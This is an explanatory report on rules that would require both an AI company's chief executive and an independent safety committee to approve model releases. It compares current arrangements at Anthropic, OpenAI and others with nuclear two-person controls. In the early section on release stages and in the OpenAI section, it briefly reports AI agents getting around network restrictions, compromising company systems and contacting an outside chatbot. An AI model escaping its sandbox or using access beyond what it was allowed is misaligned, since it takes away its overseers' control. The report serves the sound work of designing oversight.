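# Requiring both the chief executive and an independent safety committee to consent to an AI release

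## What a dual-key release rule is

A dual-key release rule allows an AI company to release a model only if both its chief executive and an independent safety committee consent. The name comes from locks that open only when two people turn separate keys. In a release rule, each consent is a "key", and the chief executive and the committee are the key holders. The committee is outside the chief executive's line of command and judges whether a model is safe enough to release. Its members may vote by simple majority or in some other way, but the rule treats the committee's decision as a single consent or refusal.

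### What companies release, and in what stages

Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, train the most capable general-purpose models. Training produces a model's weights, a very large set of numbers. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Releasing a model means deciding who may use it and on whose machines.

Companies usually release AI models in steps. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, separates research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, the company keeps a model in sandboxes (computing environments with restricted connections to other systems). During internal deployment, staff use the model while the company monitors it closely and tests its alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend). External deployment gives outside users access,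 which makes large-scale misuse possible.

External deployment has its own steps, some easier to reverse than others. A company can start with a limited group of customers it knows by name and can cut off individually. Public access through an app or a programming interface reaches far more people, but the model still runs on computers the company can switch off. Some companies also publish the model's weights for download. Nobody can recall those copies, and people who have them can retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

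"Release" here means making a model available to a new group of users, whether staff, customers or the public. One model may therefore go through several releases, each needing both consents. California's SB 53 also addresses staff use, requiring large developers to publish how they manage risk, including the risk from internal deployment (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025).

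Even this wide definition leaves out the research stage, where harm can also start. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts how AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity tests got around network restrictions between May and July 2026 and compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A release rule would not have applied to these tests. The same paper describes a release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, including which evaluations the company ran and which incidents it classed as minor. A committee that holds a key only at the end has to work with the results of those earlier decisions.

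### Who normally decides

In most companies the chief executive decides what to sell and when, under authority that the board of directors has delegated. The board can dismiss the chief executive, and it may hand part of its oversight to a committee of directors. AI companies have also published safety frameworks, which describe the dangers they test for and what they will do if a model crosses a threshold.

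Stelling and colleagues scored twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in AI and in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and the median score was 18%. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and it was unclear who had the final decision or a veto. The scores cover only the documents, so a company may be stricter in practice than its framework suggests. Anyone drafting a dual-key rule will probably have to find out who makes the decision now, because the published text may not say.

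The argument for a second decision-maker is an old one, that an interested party should not be the sole judge of its own case. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) point out that food and drug makers do not judge the safety of their own products alone, and they argue that AI companies should not decide alone what is "safe enough". Their remedy goes further than a dual-key rule, because they want government, academia and civil society to help set the thresholds. A committee that a company creates and pays for meets that demand only in part.

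### The rule as a logical AND

The rule has a simple logical form. Let C stand for "the chief executive has consented", S for "the safety committee has consented" and R for "the release may go ahead". Then:

R = C AND S

A release can go ahead only if both the chief executive and the safety committee consent. Each must actively give consent, so an answer that has not yet come has the same effect as a refusal. Either can block the release without first having to win an argument. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of a rocket launch, where the controllers ask each station in turn and a single "no-go" holds the rocket.

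The rule requires both consents only to start a release. Ending a release needs a separate provision, usually a one-key stop, which lets either key holder halt or withdraw the model alone. If withdrawal also required both consents, a chief executive could keep a dangerous model in use by withholding consent.

People confuse the dual-key rule with three other arrangements, each of which also involves an executive and some body concerned with safety.

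One is advice. OpenAI's *Updating our preparedness framework* described an internal safety group that reviewed reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, then advised the company's leadership on whether the model was safe enough to deploy. Such advice can strongly influence the decision, particularly if it is in writing and the executive would have to explain ignoring it. Formally, though, R = C, so the release goes ahead when the executive consents.

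Another arrangement is a right to object within a time limit. The chief executive gives notice of a release, and the committee has, say, fourteen days to block it. If the committee always decided in time, this would produce the same releases as a dual-key rule. The two rules differ only when the committee fails to decide, which can happen for ordinary reasons such as a tied vote, a missing quorum, a late test result, or a request for one more evaluation. In these cases, the release goes ahead under a right to object but not under a dual-key rule. A chief executive in a hurry therefore gains under a right to object by sending the committee a very long report near the end of the window, but under a dual-key rule has good reason to send the report early and answer questions about it.

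The remaining arrangement is reversal, in which the chief executive decides and the board may overturn the decision. OpenAI adopted such guidelines in December 2023. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Board Can Overrule CEO on Safety of New AI Releases* (2023) reported that the board could hold back a model even if the company's leadership had judged it safe. Reversal requires the board to notice the problem, meet and act. If it acts only after the launch, it can take a model out of an app, but it can do very little about weights that thousands of people have already downloaded.

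| Arrangement | Condition for release | What silence from the committee or board means |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-key rule | The chief executive and the committee both say yes | No release |
| Advisory committee | The chief executive says yes | The release may go ahead |
| Objection within a time limit | The chief executive says yes and the committee does not object by the deadline | No release until the deadline, then release |
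| Reversal by the board | The chief executive says yes and the board has not overturned the decision | The release goes ahead and stands |

Descriptions of real committees do not always fit one row. The news agency UNB, drawing on an Associated Press interview, described OpenAI's safety panel as having authority to halt the release of any model it deems unsafe. This authority goes far beyond advice, but it amounts to a key only if every release requires the panel's approval. The word "halt" could also describe a power to block releases that would otherwise go ahead without that approval.

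### What each key adds

The chief executive usually proposes the release or has approved the proposal before it reaches the committee, so most of the time a dual-key rule works as a committee approval requirement. Someone judging such a rule should look hardest at who sits on the committee, what information it sees and how long it has to decide.

Requiring the committee's consent adds a decision-maker with less to gain from the launch. It also improves the committee's access to information. A company can tell an advisory body that there is no time to provide a test result, but a committee whose consent is required can wait for the result before deciding.

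The chief executive's key matters when others are pushing for release. Investors may want revenue, a commercial partner may have a product waiting for the model, a government may want the capability for its own agencies, or staff may want to see their work used. Even if the committee finds nothing unsafe in the model, the chief executive can withhold consent for other reasons, such as a security team that is not ready. This protection is limited because a board that can dismiss the chief executive can appoint another who will consent, but the board would have to do this openly, which takes time and attracts attention.

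In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took the cautious side. The company listed its shares on November 19 and raised $81 billion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Eleven days later, Amodei announced that it would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. The company had also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, Lotz wrote in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026).

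This is weaker evidence for the executive's key than it may seem. These accounts don't describe investors demanding a release that Amodei refused, and the share price rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though one day's trading could have had other causes. A release rule also wouldn't cover the training delay. But the commercial pressure is real. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) concedes that competition drives a race to the bottom, though he thinks it can also spread good practice. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic entered into computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Anthropic has to pay for these commitments, and a company earns little from a model that it keeps to itself.

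Staff may push for or against a release. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic staff warn unreleased AI models are too powerful to release* (2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their internal models can be safely released.

One argument against splitting the decision at all is that it leaves no single person responsible. Rosenbacke and colleagues want an identifiable person, rather than a committee, to own every consequential decision, so that others can question that person afterwards. With two keys, the chief executive can say that the committee cleared the model, and the committee can say that the chief executive chose to launch it. A written record of who consented, and on what evidence, reduces this problem but doesn't fully remove it.

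### What a second key is for

Organisations have introduced second keys for several different purposes, and a design that serves one of them well may serve another badly.

The best-known purpose of a dual-key rule is to stop a lone wrongdoer. Under the US military's two-person concept, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon, and each person present must be able to detect a wrong act by the other. This requires constant presence and enough training to recognise tampering, but not an opinion on policy. Missile crews check whether a launch order is authentic, not whether it is wise. A release system on this pattern would stop an engineer from publishing a model's weights alone, but not a chief executive from ordering the release of an unsafe model through the proper channels.

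A dual-key rule meant to catch honest errors, rather than wrongdoing, depends on the second key holder's judgment. The second key holder must be able to get the decision right when the first gets it wrong. If the chief executive and the committee both rely on the same misleading test report, they will probably make the same mistake, which engineers call a common-cause failure. So the committee needs expertise, time and some evidence of its own. It also helps if the key holders talk freely and explain their doubts, although a designer worried about wrongdoing might prefer to limit their contact. Some systems serve both purposes. Banks, for example, have two people approve large transfers partly to prevent fraud and partly to prevent expensive mistakes.

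A second key can also protect against a stolen credential. In multi-signature authorization, a technical lock opens only when at least m of n cryptographic keys have signed. If the lock requires two of three keys, a thief who steals one cannot open it, and the owners can still open it if they lose one. This works because the keys are interchangeable. A rule for sharing power has to avoid that, because if two of the three keys belonged to people who report to the chief executive, those two could release a model without the committee.

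One purpose of a dual-key rule is to share power, giving each party a say because their interests differ. Canada accepted American nuclear warheads on its soil in 1963 under dual-key control, which made sense even if each government thought the other honest and competent. A party that holds a key for this purpose may refuse for its own reasons without explaining them. An unexplained refusal is much less useful for catching errors, because the people who built the model cannot tell what to fix.

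A rule that requires both the chief executive and a safety committee to consent to a release is mainly meant to catch errors and share power. Guarding against rogue employees and stolen passwords requires technical locks on the weights and the launch systems, which a company needs no matter who decides on releases.

Even a well-drafted rule can fail while everyone follows its wording. Capture occurs when one key holder's consent comes under the control of the other key holder or an outside interest, so the two signatures no longer reflect two independent decisions. Collusion occurs when both key holders agree, openly or tacitly, to approve a release that the rule exists to stop. Deadlock is a lasting disagreement in which only one key holder consents. Under a logical AND, the model stays unreleased until the deadlock ends.

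## Who approves a release at AI companies now

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have published documents on how they decide whether a model is safe enough to release. None of the arrangements described below requires both the chief executive and an independent safety committee to consent to every release. Anthropic's written policy comes closest, but only for one kind of case. OpenAI has a committee that can halt a release, but management can start one without the committee's consent.

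Three questions help compare the companies: whose consent does a release need, whose refusal is enough to stop it, and who only hears about the decision? To tell real authority from a mere description of a process, Rosenbacke and colleagues want a company to name the person who owns the decision, give the date the arrangement took effect, report a number that outsiders can check (such as how many decisions changed after a challenge), and identify a stopping mechanism that someone has used or tested.

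### Anthropic: the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic's approval process centres on a Risk Report, which describes what the company's models can do, what safeguards are in place, how much risk remains, and why the company thinks the benefits justify that risk. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, 2026, the company's own experts draft the report, and other staff look for gaps and weak methods. The draft and the feedback then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and make the final decision on the deployment or development plans that follow from it.

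After approving a report, they promptly send it to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, along with their decision and the staff feedback. The Trust is a body of trustees that Anthropic created to help keep the company to its public-benefit mission, and it elects some of the directors. Ordinarily, neither the board nor the Trust has to consent.

If O stands for the officer's consent, the ordinary rule is:

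R = C AND O

This works like a dual-key rule, with the officer in the committee's place. Either the chief executive or the officer can apparently block a plan by refusing to approve it, although Anthropic does not explain what happens if they disagree. Unlike an independent committee, the officer is a member of staff, and nothing in the policy prevents the chief executive from replacing an officer who refuses. The officer also interprets the policy, proposes changes to it and makes sure it has enough resources, and so judges a risk assessment produced by a programme the officer is responsible for.

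The joint approval also does not happen at every release. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and each one covers all the models the public can use at that point. For models released between reports, the officer approves "relevant" deployment decisions, and Anthropic publishes a separate analysis if a model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

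If Anthropic determines that a model its staff already use could pose significantly greater risks than earlier models, through misaligned behaviour or by automating research, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Its next Risk Report then discusses whether the decision to let staff use the model was reasonable. A dual-key rule that covered staff use would require the second consent before staff started using the model.

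### When Anthropic's board and Trust must consent

The process changes when Anthropic relies heavily on a comparison with other developers, which it calls marginal risk analysis. Suppose a rival already sells a model that can help amateurs make a biological weapon. Anthropic might argue that releasing a similar model would add little to the danger, even though the danger itself is high. If this kind of argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. With B and T for their consents, the rule becomes:

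R = C AND O AND B AND T

Silence from the Trust now has the same effect as a refusal, as it would under a dual-key rule.

Requiring more consents makes sense here because two rivals can each point to the other's model and conclude that their own release adds little risk. That argument can justify a steady rise in the total risk. Anthropic must also explain in the report how its competitors' models and safeguards compare with its own, how the comparison affected its assessment, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

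The exception is narrower than it looks. Anthropic does not specify who decides whether the comparison played a "major role", and interpreting the policy is one of the officer's duties. The chief executive and the officer could avoid the exception by basing their case on something else, such as the strength of the safeguards. The board and the Trust also approve a report that may cover many models, rather than a particular release. The board can change the policy after consulting the Trust, even if the Trust does not consent. The Trust could therefore lose its power of approval, although its role in electing directors gives it some influence.

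The Trust has firmer control over external review. Since version 3.2, in April 2026, it has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the Trust's approval when choosing the reviewers, according to Anthropic's change log. The reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days, so their comments may arrive after the chief executive and the officer have approved the plans. Anthropic wants to work towards having the external review finished before the board and the Trust consider the report, but does not yet require this.

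### How Anthropic's process has changed

Anthropic has issued nine versions of the policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. The chief executive and the officer also approved releases under version 2, but they now have more discretion.

The earlier policy tied their decision to fixed sets of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels. Under version 2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model could stay at the existing level if its capabilities were far enough from a defined threshold. If not, the company had to put the next level's safeguards in place, or quickly reduce the risk to an acceptable level until it could. In the first version, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI.

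Version 3.0, published in February 2026, replaced much of this with a judgment about risks and benefits. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It therefore separates what it plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The change gives the two approvers more room to approve a plan. Previously, they had to show that particular safeguards were in place or that the model did not need them. Now they can approve a plan if they find that its benefits justify the remaining risk.

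The board and the Trust also learn of decisions later than they used to. Under version 2.2, the chief executive and the officer had to share a decision to proceed with the board and the Trust before moving forward. Now they share it promptly after approving it. Advance notice doesn't give anyone a veto, but it does give directors a chance to object before a release. The new policy makes up for the loss of advance notice only where the board and the Trust must approve the report.

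Anthropic can still be more cautious than its policy requires. Version 3.1 made explicit that the company may pause whenever it considers it appropriate, so Amodei did not need a special provision to delay training in November 2026. But that freedom belongs to management and does not allow the Trust to order a pause.

### OpenAI: advice, a management decision and a power to halt

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group advises the company's leadership on releases. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines "leadership" as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, so a designee can give the one consent a release needs. The Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. It belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company.

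OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, sets out its standard for a release. If a model's remaining risk is above an acceptable level, OpenAI does not deploy it until further safeguards reduce the risk. If the risk is acceptable, the model "may be approved", a phrase that does not specify who approves it. OpenAI records why it considers the risk acceptable and what could later undermine that judgment. It draws on recommendations from the Safety Advisory Group and outside experts "as available and appropriate".

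OpenAI also presents material changes to the framework to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary responsible for its models in the European Union. Both bodies receive the changes "for oversight", but OpenAI does not require their approval.

The committee's real strength comes from commitments OpenAI made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025, which allow the committee to require safeguards or halt a release. The agreement let OpenAI restructure its business while leaving the nonprofit in control of the new for-profit corporation, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year later. Fortune (2025) reported that the committee had four members, with the computer scientist Zico Kolter as chair. Kolter said its remit covers the whole range of safety and security issues, from weapons of mass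 destruction to chatbots that harm people's mental health.

Let H stand for "the committee has ordered a halt". OpenAI's arrangement is then:

R = C AND NOT H

As with a right to object, management can go ahead with a release while the committee is still undecided. This may differ little in practice from a dual-key rule if management brings every important release to the committee and waits for an answer, but the protection then depends on management continuing to do so.

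### How OpenAI's committee has used its power

In trial testimony in May 2026, Kolter said that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had met no pushback. This is better evidence than a written power alone because it shows that the committee has intervened in actual releases, and how often, which is part of what Rosenbacke and colleagues ask for.

The testimony doesn't show what would happen in the hardest case, where the chief executive wants to launch a model and the committee refuses, because OpenAI's management went along with both requests for a delay. Those requests were also milder than an order to halt a release. How much the two delays matter as evidence depends on how many releases the committee considered.

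OpenAI slowed a more prominent release later that year. On August 7, the company told Axios that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). It expanded safety testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, after significantly strengthening its protections against harmful cyber actions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them.

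The Astra case shows that OpenAI can slow a valuable product when its own tests raise concerns. But Axios reported the slowdown as the company's response to its internal evaluations, and a delay that management chooses doesn't show whether the committee could have imposed one.

### Reviews at each stage of development

In November 2026, OpenAI described two safety reviews, one before a model moves from research to internal use and one before it moves to external use. Each review considers the model and its safeguards, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Before internal use, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and how easily people can monitor its behaviour. Before external release, it runs more evaluations, looks again at warnings that arose during staff use and, for the most capable models, brings in outside testers.

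The review before internal use matters because staff use gives a model much wider access. It can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages, its source code and its internal infrastructure. OpenAI calls the move to internal use a major change in risk.

It is less clear who signs these reviews. The Safety Advisory Group "may" check the decisions at each stage and the Safety and Security Committee oversees them, but 日本時事新聞 identified no person or body that must sign before a model moves to the next stage. The reviews make it more likely that someone looks at the evidence in time, but they don't add a required consent unless OpenAI specifies who must give it.

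OpenAI has proposed a much stricter rule for training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores. The documentation should ideally amount to a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about the risk, like those used in aviation and nuclear power.

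*OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes safety principles that OpenAI proposed for training frontier models. The head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist would review the safety case for a training run, and each could veto the run. Training would also pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority safety alert within a set time. The research executives in charge would answer for the safety case and for any incident, and this would count in their performance reviews. This accountability partly answers the objection that dividing a decision leaves nobody responsible for it.

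According to 凤凰网, OpenAI has started to put these guidelines into practice. They resemble a dual-key rule in form more than the company's release process does, because three company executives each hold a veto. However, the guidelines cover training, not release, and if the chief executive pressed all three to continue, no outside body would need to agree.

OpenAI also has a central system that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but the people involved may take much longer to act. On September 20, 2026, a research agent found a gap in its network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the company took two and a half hours to stop the job, 日本時事新聞 reported. Designers of a one-key stop need to decide who can give the order without further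 permission, as well as how fast the switch works.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

The other large developers mostly leave release decisions to internal bodies or executives. The frameworks described here date from 2025, and such documents can change quickly, as Anthropic's did with five versions in 2026.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* requires consent for the general release of the company's most dangerous models. Once a model reaches a "critical capability level", a defined point at which it could cause severe harm without safeguards, Google can't make it generally available until an appropriate corporate governance body finds the safety case adequate. But Google uses its own internal councils for this, and the requirement doesn't apply to models below the critical levels.

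Under Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, executive officers or their delegates make the final decision on a release. They receive a written recommendation that explains why the safeguards are adequate and why the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* gives the decision to a leadership team, which can approve a model, ask for more testing or require further safeguards. Both companies make clear who decides, but everyone who recommends or approves a release works within management.

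xAI's *Risk Management Framework* relies on risk owners, employees who are responsible for reducing particular risks. This gives outsiders someone to hold responsible if a safeguard fails. Responsibility for a risk does not, however, give a risk owner the power to refuse a release.

Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that at most AI companies, an outsider can ask questions, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. The same is true under all four of these frameworks.

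### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Reuters reported in early December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, had since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

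Internal controls are procedures, such as required approvals and records of who made a decision, that a company uses to make sure people follow its rules. The standards could therefore make it easier to find out who approved a release and whether they had the authority to. They could also require a second consent, but having an internal safety team or an outside auditor does not guarantee one. A safety team usually reports to management, and an auditor normally checks whether a company followed its procedures. If those procedures let the chief executive decide alone, a company could pass the audit even if no one else had consented to the release.

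### How close each arrangement comes to a dual-key rule

The table rates each arrangement against the definition of a dual-key rule.

| Arrangement | Whose consent it requires | Who else can stop it, or is told | Match with a dual-key rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ordinary Risk Report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Trust are told afterwards | Partial: two consents, but the officer is an employee |
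| Anthropic, case based largely on comparison with rivals | Chief executive, officer, board and Trust | External reviewers may comment | Closest: outside consent, but only for some reports |
| OpenAI, release | Leadership | Safety and Security Committee can halt; Safety Advisory Group advises | Partial: independent power to stop, but no required consent |
| OpenAI, proposed rule for training | Each of several senior managers | Unanswered safety alerts pause the run | Partial: several vetoes, but all internal and not for releases |
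| Google DeepMind, model at a critical capability level | An internal governance body | No outside veto | Partial: required consent, but no independent body |
| Microsoft | Executive officers or their delegates | Staff make a recommendation | Weak: management decides |
| Meta | A leadership team | Staff provide the risk assessment | Weak: management decides |
| xAI | No second consent specified | Risk owners manage particular risks | Weak: responsibility without a stated veto |

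Anthropic's exception comes closest to a dual-key rule because a body that does not report to the chief executive must actively give its approval. To become a dual-key rule, the exception would have to apply to every release, including for staff use, whether or not the company compares itself with rivals. The outside body would need the expertise to judge a model's safety, and the board would need that body's consent to take away its power to block releases.

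OpenAI's committee appears to have more independent authority over ordinary releases than Anthropic's Trust. The committee can halt a model that management wants to release, whereas the Trust usually learns of the decision after the chief executive and the officer have made it. With a fairly small change to its rules, OpenAI could require management to get the committee's written consent before each release.

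## What the nuclear two-person concept requires

The US military's rules for handling nuclear weapons specify in detail what a second person must know and be able to do before their presence counts as a check, which makes them useful to anyone drafting a dual-key rule. They are less useful as a guide to the release decision itself, because the people they govern carry out someone else's orders.

### The Air Force procedure

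The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013), or Air Force Instruction 91-104, set out a procedure for applying the two-person concept. "Surety" is the military's word for safety, security and control combined. A unit first identifies its no-lone zones, the areas where at least two authorised people must be present during any task. It then limits entry to people who qualify.

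Two people form a valid team only if each of them:

- holds a certificate of personal reliability;
- knows the surety requirements of the task;
- can promptly detect an incorrect act or unauthorised procedure;
- has completed nuclear surety training; and
- has an assignment to that particular task.

The ability to detect a wrong act matters most for a release rule. If a guard watches a technician rewire a weapon but doesn't understand the wiring, the technician is in effect working alone.

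The reliability certificate comes from a screening programme. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear matters, lists the programme's requirements as a security investigation, a medical evaluation, a review of the person's file, a check of their qualifications and an interview. Officials re-evaluate people periodically and remove anyone who no longer meets the standard.

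Some pairs don't count as a team even though both people have a good reason to be there. Two people with only interim certification, which usually means that part of their screening is unfinished, cannot work together, because each needs a fully certified partner. Entry controllers, who decide who may enter the zone, cannot pair with someone inside it. The Air Force doesn't explain this rule, but a person watching the entrance would presumably see little of the work. One qualified person and a visitor who doesn't qualify are not enough either, because the visitor needs two escorts.

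The Air Force reports a violation if a lone person in a no-lone zone had the chance to tamper with a weapon, even if the person touched nothing. There is no violation if the person was out of sight in a lavatory with no access to the weapon. Nobody has to prove intent or wait for harm. A company could borrow this test and treat it as a breach whenever one employee could have released a model alone.

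Team members must also take "immediate, positive steps" to prevent or stop a wrong act, and report it to a supervisor at once. Their duty lasts until authorised people relieve them or they have secured the weapon. Military personnel who neglect this duty break military law, so someone who ignores a partner's tampering can also be punished.

The instruction allows a departure from the rule in an emergency that immediately threatens people's safety or a weapon's security. A war-plan exercise doesn't qualify, and the exception doesn't cover using the weapon. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) permit many deviations in an emergency, but a crew still cannot launch without a valid, authenticated order. An AI release rule is similar if it lets either party stop a release alone but requires both to consent to one.

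### What has replaced the 2013 instruction

The instruction is no longer in force under its old number. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) replaced it and four related instructions in March 2020.

In the new text, the U.S. Air Force (2020) kept the five team requirements, the bars on pairing and the duty to intervene, but described a more modest purpose. The purpose had been to ensure that a lone individual "cannot" perform a wrong act on a weapon, and is now to "minimize and detect" opportunities to do so. The Air Force also raised the standard for escorts, who now "must", rather than "should", be capable of detecting a wrong act.

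The 2020 rules also place more emphasis on what people know. Anyone with access to Sigma 14 information, secrets about how someone might defeat a weapon's protections, cannot join a team that has access to a weapon. During maintenance in a launch centre, one qualified person may watch the lift door alone if staff have removed all the centre's critical components. Two combination locks must then secure the entrance, and no one may know both combinations. If the person watching the door holds one of them, the maintenance team must also seal the door with a numbered wire and check the number with an office elsewhere. The team may not keep spare seals on site, so a person who broke the seal could not secretly replace it.

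The Air Force tests people's knowledge of the job before they work with nuclear weapons. The exam is closed-book and has at least 20 questions, and people need 80% to pass. Those who fail must retrain and take a different exam. Everyone repeats the training every 15 months.

These requirements are still broadly current policy. The 2023 missile rules, which the Air Force last changed in December 2024, still require two authorised people who can each detect an incorrect procedure. The Department of Defense reissued its overall policy, *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), the same month.

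### How a Minuteman crew launches a missile

The Minuteman is the US Air Force's land-based nuclear missile. Two officers, a commander and a deputy, sit in an underground launch control centre and have primary responsibility for ten missiles in separate silos. The equipment has changed since the 1960s, but the main launch steps have stayed much the same.

1. The crew hears an alarm and receives a coded order.
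2. Both officers check that the order is genuine by comparing its code with one in a sealed authenticator. They keep the authenticators in a safe with two locks, as a 2015 photograph in Air Force Global Strike Command's *MAF life* shows, and it takes both officers to open it.
3. They take out the launch keys. In the version of the centre that Cannon (2018), in *Launch Control Equipment Building and Launch Control Center Walk-Through Description*, describes, the key container also opens only with both officers' combinations.
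4. The commander reads out the codes, and the deputy verifies and repeats them.
5. The officers turn their switches at the same moment. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* gives the distance between the switches as 12 feet, too far for one person to reach both.
6. This sends one "launch vote" to the missiles. A second vote has to come from another launch centre or from an airborne command post.

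The launch sequence took less than five minutes with the Minuteman II, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles*. Wiese, an Air Force writer, reports in *The myth of the big red button* that in the current system, the two officers turn one key and three cooperative switches together.

The procedure has two layers of consent. A launch centre votes to launch only when its commander and deputy both consent, and the missile launches at once if two centres vote to launch. The second layer protects against two officers in one locked room agreeing to do wrong, or one of them forcing the other, which the first layer cannot prevent.

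### What the other launch centres can stop

The other centres can also block a launch. At least two centres in a squadron must normally monitor each missile and be able to inhibit it, which means sending a command that cancels a launch. A crew that sees signs of an unauthorised launch command must begin inhibiting immediately. Cannon, a retired chief master sergeant, recalls that the launch switch needed a special key, while crews normally left the panel's plastic cover open so they could reach the inhibit switch instantly.

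The safety rules suggest that one crew might be able to launch alone after a delay, although an officer told Wiese that it cannot. A single vote starts a timer, which the U.S. Air Force sets to at least 30 minutes so that other centres have time to notice the vote and inhibit it. The timer would make little sense unless a lone vote could take effect once the time ran out, presumably so that one surviving centre could still carry out an order after an attack. If so, the second layer is a dual-key rule for a fast launch but only a right to object for a slow one. A rogue crew would also need a launch code from outside.

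Wiese reports that several centres together can override another centre's inhibit command against an authorised launch. A dual-key release rule gives each key holder a firmer veto, because neither can be overridden unless the rule's designer includes a provision for it.

The rules also cover the loss of a partner. If only one centre can still monitor and inhibit a missile, crews must either lock the missile in a safe state or begin "single launch control center" operations. In normal conditions, the remaining centre must then erase its launch codes and keep only the code for inhibiting, so that it can stop a launch but not start one. At high readiness, the crew may keep its launch codes, and the Air Force puts a second crew into the same centre as soon as it can. An equivalent rule for an AI company whose safety committee had lost its quorum would let the chief executive withdraw models but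 not release them until the company had filled the seats.

None of this works if everyone knows the code to the lock. Blair (2015), a former Minuteman launch officer, wrote that before 1977 crews had to set an unlocking panel to eight zeroes to fire, and that they all knew this code. The Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used such a code to enable or launch a Minuteman. If Blair is right, the lock added almost nothing to the crews' own two-person procedure.

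### Thor missiles and two governments

Two Minuteman officers belong to the same air force and answer to the same commanders. By contrast, Britain and the United States shared control of the Thor missiles that Britain hosted from 1958 to 1963. The Royal Air Force operated the sixty American-built missiles, but the United States kept custody of the warheads because American law did not allow it to hand them over. The agreement of February 1958 required a joint decision by the two governments for any launch.

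The equipment reflected the agreement by giving each country a key. A British launch officer's key controlled the missile's countdown, and an American authentication officer's key allowed the warhead to arm. With only their own key, the British could at most launch a missile that would not produce a nuclear explosion, while the Americans could arm the warhead but not launch the missile.

Each officer waited for orders from a separate government, so neither could order the other to turn a key. This arrangement resembles a chief executive and an independent committee much more closely than a Minuteman crew does. The two governments could also disagree for political reasons about whether to launch, as the United Nations and NATO later did over air strikes in Bosnia. The officers at the missile site had no part in that argument, and their keys served to prevent a launch unless both governments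 had agreed to it.

A version of this arrangement still exists for American bombs that allied aircraft would carry in wartime. Under the *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014), the American unit that guards the weapons hands them to an allied unit only after a valid order has arrived through both American and NATO channels.

### The president decides alone

These checks all apply to people below the president, who alone can authorize the use of American nuclear weapons. The two-person concept does not apply to the president's decision. No cabinet member can curb an order to strike, as Princeton Alumni Weekly noted, and NTI's *The President and Nuclear Weapons* adds that no statute limits the president's authority to use the weapons. Advisers may well take part in a conference before the order, but the president doesn't need their agreement.

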